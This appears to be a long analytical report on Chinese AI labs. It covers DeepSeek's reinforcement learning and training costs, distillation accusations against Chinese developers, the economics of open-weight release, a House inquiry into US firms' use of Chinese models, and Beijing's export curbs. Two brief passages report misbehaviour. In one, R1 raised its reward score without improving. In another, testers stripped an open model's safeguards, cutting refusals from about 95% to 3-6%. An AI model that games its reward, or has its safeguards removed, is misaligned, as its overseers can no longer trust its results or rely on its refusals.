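DeepSeek developed R1 in response to OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had shown that models did better when they reasoned at length, but it had not published its training method, so DeepSeek had to find its own. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. DeepSeek chose mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with automatic tests, so a simple program could give out the rewards and nobody had to write worked solutions.

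*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, called group relative policy optimization. The model writes 16 answers to each question. Each answer then gets a score

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from the question.

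An older method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the rewards. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for this second model, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

DeepSeek first applied the method directly to V3's base model, with no worked examples of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the share of problems the model solved rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer answers and check its work more often. Its answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so for the final R1 DeepSeek added training on readable examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with o1's 79.2%, and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with o1's 75.7%.

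Reinforcement learning is weaker where no program can check the answer. For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek used another model to score the answers, and R1 could learn to raise its score without improving. In one run the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. Programs can test software engineering work, but the tests took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on it, and R1 improved only modestly on V3 there.

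### What V3 cost

The best-known number about DeepSeek is the price of V3, about $5.6 million. It comes from multiplying the hours that the chips worked by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
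| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The estimate depends on the assumed rent, and at $3 an hour V3 would have cost $8.4 million. The omissions matter more, including earlier research and experiments, which DeepSeek points out are not counted. The estimate also leaves out salaries, data and the cost of serving the model to users, and buying 2,048 chips costs far more upfront than renting them for two months. If DeepSeek divided its compute the way MiniMax and Z.ai do, its experiments cost more than the final run, and including them would more than double the compute bill.

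The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of one training run, but it doesn't cover the cost of building a company that can make V3, so it can fairly be compared only with the cost of a single run elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 about ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. A tenfold saving is large, but DeepSeek achieved it months after OpenAI made o1, when training methods in general had improved.

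### What changed in 2026

Developers kept these methods in their 2026 models and adapted them to agents. An agent that spends hours on a programming task builds up a long record of files, commands and results, which it has to consult at every step. Ordinary attention requires a lot of compute for such long records, because doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens.

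*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer that reduce the computation and cache needed for long texts. The first kind merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and reads only the most relevant merged entries. The second merges many more tokens into each entry and reads every entry. In V4-Flash, the smaller version, the first kind picks 512 entries at a time and the second merges 128 tokens into one entry, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). The second kind therefore stores a text of one million tokens in about 7,800 entries. At that length, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed.

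DeepSeek also used a smaller share of each model per token, and trained on much more text. The last column applies the same rule of thumb as before:

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Share | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
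| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train V4-Pro as V3, so it did not rely on efficiency alone. V4-Pro still took less than half the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a far weaker model released three years earlier. V4's experts store their parameters in four bits. This saves memory but doesn't speed up calculation on today's chips, though DeepSeek expects it could make future chips a third more efficient.

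Chinese developers follow one another as well as following the Americans. Independent researchers created Muon, V4's main training algorithm, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had already shown how to use it on large models.

Z.ai worked on reinforcement learning for agents. In the simplest form of the method, the model learns only after every attempt in a batch has ended. With agents, one attempt may take minutes and another hours, so many chips sit idle. *GLM-5* (2026), the paper on GLM-5.2's predecessor, describes an asynchronous method that lets the model keep learning from long tasks as results come in. Z.ai also adapted the model to seven makes of Chinese chip, which illustrates the engineering work Graylin describes.

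Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July and the strongest Chinese model of that summer, relied more on size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, close to the roughly three trillion that the blogger scaling01 reports as an estimate for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and more than scaling01 infers for Anthropic's Opus models. It also generally needs more reasoning than its American rivals to reach an answer.

### Distillation

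Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can learn more from a teacher's answer, which shows how to do the task, than from a reward that only marks its own attempt right or wrong. In the strict sense, distillation trains the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which usually requires direct access to the teacher. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, but they can still train a student on that text or have the closed model grade the student's work.

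Developers routinely distill their own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming, agent tasks and following instructions, then distilled them into one model. In 2025 it had used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own models, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the text V3 had trained on. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on the AIME, close to R1's 79.8%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so distillation gives a small model only part of a large model's ability.

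The dispute is over distillation without the consent of the teacher model's owner. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models.

Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

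In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He wrote that the resulting products appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

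The dispute over distillation intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3. A week after the release, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make the model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a joint advisory. Anthropic has separately named seven laboratories (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

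China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless the day after the advisory. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

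Anthropic and the ministry agree that distillation is widely used and legitimate. Anthropic objects that the accounts broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. The ministry's reply that everyone distils does not address that objection.

DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have gained some knowledge from them indirectly, but DeepSeek says it did not include such answers on purpose. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress in April that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. According to DeepSeek's paper, however, most of R1's reasoning examples came from DeepSeek's own models. Outsiders cannot determine who is right because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

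### How much distillation helps

Anthropic counted exchanges but did not measure how much they improved anyone's model. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, more than 20 times what DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. That is enough to noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training. Epoch's estimate implies about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek only about 1.2 billion. If Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is close to complete, Claude's answers can explain little of what V4 can do. But the count covers only one American company's models, and only the exchanges that company had detected by February.

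How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the savings were several-fold on graduate-level science questions but more than a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. This difference suggests that distillation can make a model look better on particular tests than it is in general. Olmo 3, an American open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, though other improvements may have contributed. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

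Kimi K3's results have become evidence in the dispute. The model did well on general tests and poorly on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples. The results fit that explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had not trained its model for hacking. Kimi K3 was also weak at very hard mathematics, which those safeguards do not block.

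Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that other researchers found the case against Moonshot weak and pointed to the model's own technical innovations. The timing also weakens the strongest version of the charge, because Claude Fable 5 went on sale only 37 days before Kimi K3 appeared, so its answers could have influenced only the last stages of training. Older Claude models, however, had been available for much longer.

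The blogger scaling01 looked for evidence of distillation in how fast models improved. On the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot and Z.ai have improved faster than the American companies since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could luck or a focus on skills that the index tests. The comparison also includes only the two fastest-improving Chinese developers. Distillation plausibly contributed something to recent Chinese models, but nobody has shown that they would be far weaker without it.

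### Can a follower's methods produce a lead?

A method narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than it helps those with a lot. Most of DeepSeek's inventions stop narrowing the gap once they are public, because an American company can read how V3 compresses its cache, for example, and apply the method on ten times as many chips. Some advances even favour the larger company. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saves more compute as training runs get larger.

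Distillation favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. But the leader can restrict access to its best model, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Distillation also yields less as the student model approaches its teacher's level. To improve further, the follower needs to do its own reinforcement learning, which takes compute. If distillation made a follower's compute three times as effective, a leader with ten times the compute would still have an advantage of more than three to one.

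American companies also attract more of the best researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also finds that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

The term "follower" undersells DeepSeek, whose compressed attention and group-based reinforcement learning were original. Scarcity may even encourage such work, because a company with few chips has good reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of them, while a company about to start an enormous training run tends to keep to methods it knows. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not require a stronger model to imitate, so the method does not limit a follower to the leader's level. A developer that has nearly caught up needs only one good idea of its own to move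 ahead.

According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs a model. A company short of compute can use that skill to get more out of each chip, although Anthropic can do the same with its own model.

Gul expects different Chinese developers to get ahead in different fields, as ByteDance has with video, but none to beat the Americans at everything. This seems much more likely than an overall lead, because leading in one field takes less compute than leading in all of them. It would also be harder for American companies to prevent, since they would have to stay ahead in every field at once.

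The amount of compute a developer has probably matters more for an overall lead than how cleverly it uses that compute. Even after all these efficiency gains, DeepSeek put V4 about three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may be widening. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres at enormous scale while export controls hold Chinese companies back. Epoch AI is much less sure about what happens after that. A breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change the forecast, as could a Chinese decision to spend far more on compute in pursuit of AGI. Epoch AI sees signs of such a shift in China's latest five-year plan.

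## Why Chinese developers publish their model weights

Training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million, according to an estimate that Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy cite in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model, and often sell access to it, without paying the developer. Most of the leading Chinese developers still publish weights, though several used to keep their best models closed and some continue to do so.

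### From Llama to R1

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese developers rushed to build their own language models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that many started from Llama, a family of models whose weights the American company Meta had published. Building on Llama saved them the most expensive stage of training but left them dependent on Meta's next release.

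Alibaba launched its own series, Qwen, in April 2023 and released two more generations in 2024. China's open models began to outnumber its closed ones in 2023. Using Epoch AI's data, Luong (2026) counts 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, while the American count rose from 213 to 622. The paper, *Two Loops*, was written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In July 2025, China's State Council Information Office put the number of Chinese open models at 1,509. Luong warns that some such counts treat every adapted version as a new model.

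A licence sets out what people may do with the weights they download. Early Chinese licences often kept large companies from using a model freely, and the terms became looser in 2025:

| Model | Released | Main licence terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, some sizes | September 2024 | Limits on commercial use |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | MIT licence: anyone may use, change and redistribute the model |
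| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0: similar freedoms, plus permission to use any patents involved |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | MIT licence, but very large commercial users must credit the model |

Moonshot's condition for Kimi K2 applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

R1's success persuaded other companies that had kept their models closed to publish their weights. Z.ai had kept its flagship closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said R1 showed its leaders that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from it. He said a company has to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it" (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest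 advocates of closed models.

In March 2024, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said he expected closed models to win because they attract more talent and money. He argued that publishing a leading model would therefore probably be irrational. "It's the laggards who might do that instead," he said. Sixteen months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2. When an interviewer then asked Yang whether the company had done so out of belief or as a market tactic, he said it was a mixture of both.

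Competition probably explains these reversals better than a change of opinion does. Once DeepSeek had given away a strong model, a rival could charge for a closed one only if it was clearly better or more convenient.

Meta, by contrast, moved away from publishing its weights in 2025. It withheld its most powerful Llama 4 model, and by the end of the year reporters expected its next flagship to be closed. According to Luong, one reason was concern that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had used Llama to improve their own models. By then, Chinese developers could build on Qwen and DeepSeek models instead of Llama.

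### What a developer gains

Publishing the weights helps with customers who distrust Chinese companies. A foreign business that uses a Chinese developer's servers has to send its data there, and the developer could cut off its access. A business that downloads the model can run it on machines it controls, and the developer cannot switch it off. Li said Z.ai would not get into the American market with a closed model because "people just don't accept your API", meaning the service through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer. A downloaded model may still avoid politically sensitive topics or write insecure code.

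A popular open model also helps attract staff. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing was more a cultural act than a commercial one and that it earned the company respect. That respect matters for hiring because DeepSeek pays far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Luong adds that widely downloaded models helped Moonshot and MiniMax find investors, customers and engineers.

Another possible motive is that publishing weights lets a developer with few chips reach far more users than it could serve itself. Training occupies a set of chips for weeks or months and then ends, but serving a model takes more chips as the number of users grows. When users download the model, they or their cloud providers supply those chips.

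Kotasthane and colleagues reject the explanation that Chinese developers publish their weights because they are short of chips. They argue that Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity, and that Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese cloud company, has published the most models. If a chip shortage were the reason, they say, Alibaba would have kept its models closed and the startups would have published theirs.

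By 2026, however, the developers with less computing power were generally the more open ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai published their flagship models, while Alibaba kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed and ByteDance kept its Doubao models closed. This doesn't prove that a shortage of chips was the reason, because the startups also need publicity more than Alibaba and ByteDance do. Luong notes that data centres in some subsidised inland regions ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity, but this doesn't rule out a shortage, because the idle machines may not suit a startup with a large new model and customers who expect fast responses. The cost of serving models is a plausible motive for the startups but not for Alibaba.

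Open weights also put pressure on American prices. Any hosting company can offer a published model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it, with nothing added to pay for training. This makes it hard for an American developer to charge much more for a closed model of similar ability. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) says buyers typically get about 90% of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) argues that such competition, which it attributes partly to theft, undermines the roughly $700 billion that American companies will spend on AI infrastructure this year.

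Weakening OpenAI and Anthropic is a poor reason for a startup acting alone to publish its model weights. Moonshot bears the full cost of giving a model away, including lower prices for its own service, while every competitor of the two American companies shares the benefit. The tactic makes more sense for a government, or for a company that earns its money from other businesses.

Alibaba can make money from open models because it sells cloud computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for training and running AI, much of which Alibaba hopes to serve. Its cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute a significant part of that growth to developers who used free Qwen models on Alibaba's paid servers. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen for its main language model, which may bring Alibaba more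 cloud customers in Southeast Asia.

Finally, outsiders may improve a published model. ByteDance adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to caption videos, and in late 2025 the result became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, says Chinese companies share their models because they can't win with closed ones, and he compares them to a study group whose members learn from one another's public work.

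But the company that publishes a model may gain little directly from the improvements outsiders make to it. Yang said that open weights help Moonshot find customers, such as a startup that trains a specialised legal assistant on top of Kimi K2, but do not help it improve its base model. If he is right, outside improvements benefit Chinese AI as a whole more than they benefit Moonshot.

### The "two loops" argument

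Luong's paper makes the most ambitious case that open weights could give China a lasting advantage. It argues that two cycles, one in software and one in industry, reinforce each other.

The software cycle starts when a developer publishes a good model. Many people adopt it because it costs them little or nothing and they can adapt it. Some publish their adapted versions, which other developers learn from or build on. The next generation of models is therefore better and attracts even more users. Developers also avoid repeating work that others have already published.

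The industrial cycle starts when a factory, logistics firm or robot maker adapts one of these models to its own work. The system produces records of real operations, such as images of faulty parts, that nobody could collect from the internet. Engineers train the model further on these records, and the firm uses the improved model for harder tasks, which produce more data. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong that inspected quality using AI with high-definition cameras, which reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than one million renminbi (about $140,000) a year.

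Small models connect the two cycles, because the software cycle supplies free models that a firm can adapt in days and the industrial cycle supplies places to use them. A model that checks parts on a production line does not need a frontier model's abilities. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work inside AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. American export controls restrict the chips that developers need for frontier training, but do little to stop a factory from adapting a small model. On this argument, China could gain an economic advantage from AI even if its best models stayed months behind America's.

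Each step is plausible, but the argument depends on information reaching model developers, and a downloaded model sends nothing back to them. The factory owns its inspection images and may have no reason to share them with Alibaba or a competing factory. Luong acknowledges part of this problem and quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". China's data laws also restrict sharing. The Guangdong factory is evidence that AI can save a manufacturer money, but not that factory data improved anyone's general model.

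China also can't keep the benefits of the software cycle to itself. Anysphere, the American maker of the Cursor programming tool, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. The industrial cycle is more specific to China because it depends on the size of the country's manufacturing sector. It would exist with closed Chinese models too, though cheap open ones probably speed it up.

### How many people use Chinese models

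No one can count all the users of open-weight models, because anyone can run a downloaded copy privately. Researchers therefore use partial measures, which give very different impressions:

| Measure | Result | What it misses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | Chinese developers 17.1%, American 15.8% | Whether anyone used the model afterwards | Meinhardt and colleagues |
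| New adapted models on Hugging Face, September 2025 | 63% had a Chinese base model | Closed models and private adaptations | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Use through OpenRouter, late 2024 to late 2025 | Chinese open models rose from 1.2% to nearly 30% | Direct sales and privately run models | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| Visits to language-model websites, August 2025 | American models 93% | Downloaded models and use inside other software | Luong |

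Download counts overstate some kinds of use and understate others. A company's test servers may fetch the same model hundreds of times, while another company downloads it once and serves millions of customers. The two-thirds of downloads that came from neither Chinese nor American developers also reflect the many kinds of model on the website, most of them nowhere near the frontier.

The number of adapted versions of a model shows how much developers like to build on it. Qwen had more than 100,000 adapted versions on Hugging Face by the end of 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues put the number above 200,000 in August 2026. But these totals include compressed copies and experiments that few people use. They also leave out closed American models, because nobody can download those and upload a changed version.

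The model marketplace OpenRouter measures actual use, but its customers are mostly developers who shop around. It counts tokens rather than spending, which favours cheap models. If Chinese models handled 30% of the tokens at Kimi K2.5's price and American models handled the rest at GPT-5.2's price, the Chinese models would earn only about 10% of the revenue.

American companies are far ahead with the general public. ChatGPT had 5.7 billion web visits in December 2025, nearly 13 times as many as DeepSeek. But a person who chats with Airbnb's customer service may be using Qwen without knowing it, and web visits don't count that use. The evidence supports a Chinese lead in open models and an American lead in consumer chatbots, but it doesn't show who leads in business use overall.

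Luong cites a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz who roughly estimated that 80% of American startups use Chinese base models. The figure is the investor's impression rather than a survey result.

### What a congressional inquiry found

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which looks more closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had opened the inquiry in April.

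Airbnb says it runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, a low threshold for a company of its size. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that the base model was Chinese only after an independent developer identified it.

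Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely Americans use Chinese models and how much Chinese developers gain from it.

Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the chairmen found startups and Fortune 500 companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairmen concede that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. The best American one ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest ranking they reviewed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The chairmen put the Chinese share of downloads from the leading website for open models at 41% over the previous year. That is much higher than the 17.1% in the table, but the two figures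 cover different periods and may include different kinds of model.

The chairmen compare this trend with the spread of equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a list of the AI models inside each software product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in high-risk parts of critical infrastructure.

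Their own evidence weakens the comparison. DoorDash said that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. A customer that has downloaded a model can also keep using it whatever the developer does, so China gains less power to cut off service than a supplier of network equipment has. But the developer can change the terms for the next version, and a company that has built its products around Qwen may find it awkward to switch.

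Models are harder to control than equipment in that anyone can adapt and rename them. The chairmen also warn about misuse. According to Bot Mutiny, they cite an assessment in which testers spent an estimated $4,400 weakening the safeguards of Z.ai's newest model, which reduced its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Powerful open-weight models carry this risk whichever country their developer comes from.

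In August, Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, called the inquiry an attempt to protect American technological dominance that would raise costs for companies and consumers. Their claim about costs has some merit, given what the chairmen concede about the American alternatives.

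### State strategy or commercial choice?

The chairmen call open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They point to the State Council's instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and to researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that state investment funds and subsidised computing help the developers bear heavy losses.

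Cheung and Wang also see a calculated national strategy, though they give more weight to China's own needs. Published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to the best domestic models. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run the models offline, without depending on a foreign supplier. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that when other countries accept Chinese models, they will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules".

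Heads of Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 that the government had not pressed them to close their weights, and that Alibaba's more closed approach to some models was a business decision. Graylin concludes that commerce explains open release better than politics does. The executives had reason to play down government influence, because a company that seems to follow government orders will struggle to win foreign customers. They also denied only pressure to close their weights, which does not rule out government encouragement to release them.

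The order of events is more reliable evidence. The government praised open source in its 2017 AI plan, but often in vague terms. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and the premier invited its founder to a high-level meeting only after V3 had made the company known. Kotasthane and colleagues also find no evidence that the state was involved in R1. They think the enthusiasm abroad persuaded officials that open models could bring China influence.

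ByteDance and Alibaba have kept flagship models closed without any visible penalty, which would be unlikely if the government had ordered companies to publish their weights. The best explanation is that companies began publishing for business reasons and the state then adopted a practice that suited it. State support since then has been mostly indirect, such as talent programmes and computing infrastructure, though some local governments now fund open-source projects directly. Provincial governments also offer vouchers worth 20% to 50% of the cloud costs of training.

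The Chinese government has allowed developers to publish their weights even though nobody can recall them afterward, so open release is some evidence about China's strategy, even if no official ordered it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, notes that observers had predicted ever since R1 that the government would force developers to stop publishing weights, yet the releases continued. In 2026, however, officials began to consider limits on the most capable models.

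American developers also use open models to win influence. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) examines how developers in both countries do so and recommends stronger American support for open models.

### How developers earn money, and why some close their models

Most developers of open models charge for something other than the weights. Z.ai sells access to models on its own servers, which suits customers who don't want to run a large model themselves. Alibaba sells cloud computing and adapts Qwen for businesses. DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. At least 72 local government agencies had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025, but it is unclear how much the company earned from this.

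These businesses earn little in China. Graylin found that Chinese customers pay for video generation, but that chatbots and other text services bring in hardly any meaningful revenue. Luong explains that Chinese consumers are less willing than others to pay for software. Competition also keeps earnings low, since developers had registered 820 language models with the Chinese internet regulator by early 2026. Foreign customers have become the main source of growth.

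A developer can survive on low revenue while investors or the state cover its losses. According to Graylin, DeepSeek has no conventional business model and is now partly state-owned, and its valuation rests on its fame and expected state support. DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its weights. Other startups that plan to expand abroad often resist offers of state investment, because government ownership can deter foreign customers.

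Stock market listings may change these incentives. MiniMax raised $619 million in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day of trading. Other developers have listed or are preparing to. Investors were evidently not deterred by MiniMax publishing its model weights, and the attention this attracts may even have raised the share price. But shareholders will eventually want profits, and it is hard to recover the cost of ever larger training runs from a model that any hosting company can sell access to.

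In January 2026 Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba in which the technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while managers cared more about revenue from paid access. Cheung and Wang say the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba keeps flagships such as Qwen3-Max closed and publishes other Qwen models, so it can attract developers with free models and charge those who need the best one.

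Startups have found other ways to limit access to their models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but did not publish the weights until 27 July, so for 11 days customers could get the model only from Moonshot. The House chairmen report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms let a developer charge the companies most able to pay while researchers and small firms still use the model for free.

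Yang's remark about laggards implies that developers are more tempted to close their models as they approach first place. Moonshot kept Kimi K3 open in July, when the model took first place on a leaderboard for front-end web programming. Moonshot might have earned more from each customer by closing it, but would probably have lost some of the foreign customers who wanted a Chinese model only because they could run it themselves.

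## How Beijing began to restrict what leaves the country

While Chinese developers were publishing model weights for anyone to download, the authorities began to stop other kinds of AI technology from going abroad. They blocked the sale of a company, then discussed limits on the models themselves, and in October 2026 published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies.

### Companies, people and money

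Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, became well known in the spring of 2025 for its AI agent. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Within two weeks, several Chinese government departments had opened an investigation, according to Rong Zhihui (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No getting away now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"). In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus said in August that the deal was over and it was independent again.

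Manus had already left China when it was sold, so the authorities were claiming a say over technology because engineers had developed it in China. A research institute at Fudan University criticised what it called the "bath-style" way of going abroad, in which a firm develops its technology in China, sets up a shell company in Singapore and sells the package to a large American company.

The authorities also investigated whether other AI startups that moved abroad had broken export-control law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In early June they tightened control over foreign deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data, and a State Council regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July.

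China has also extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies, The Straits Times reports. These curbs can protect knowledge that rules about files and contracts don't cover. An engineer who takes a job abroad knows how the old employer's experiments turned out, including failures nobody wrote up. But the curbs can also keep researchers from conferences where they would have learned something.

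The state can also protect a company from foreign takeover by owning part of it. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned, and a state shareholder could oppose a sale. The authorities hardly seem to need this power, since they stopped the sale of Manus through regulation. State ownership probably matters more because it gives the company money and the state early information about the company's plans. DeepSeek also has large private backers. It raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

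### The July 2026 meetings

On 8 July 2026 The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, NDRC officials attended, and the companies present included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

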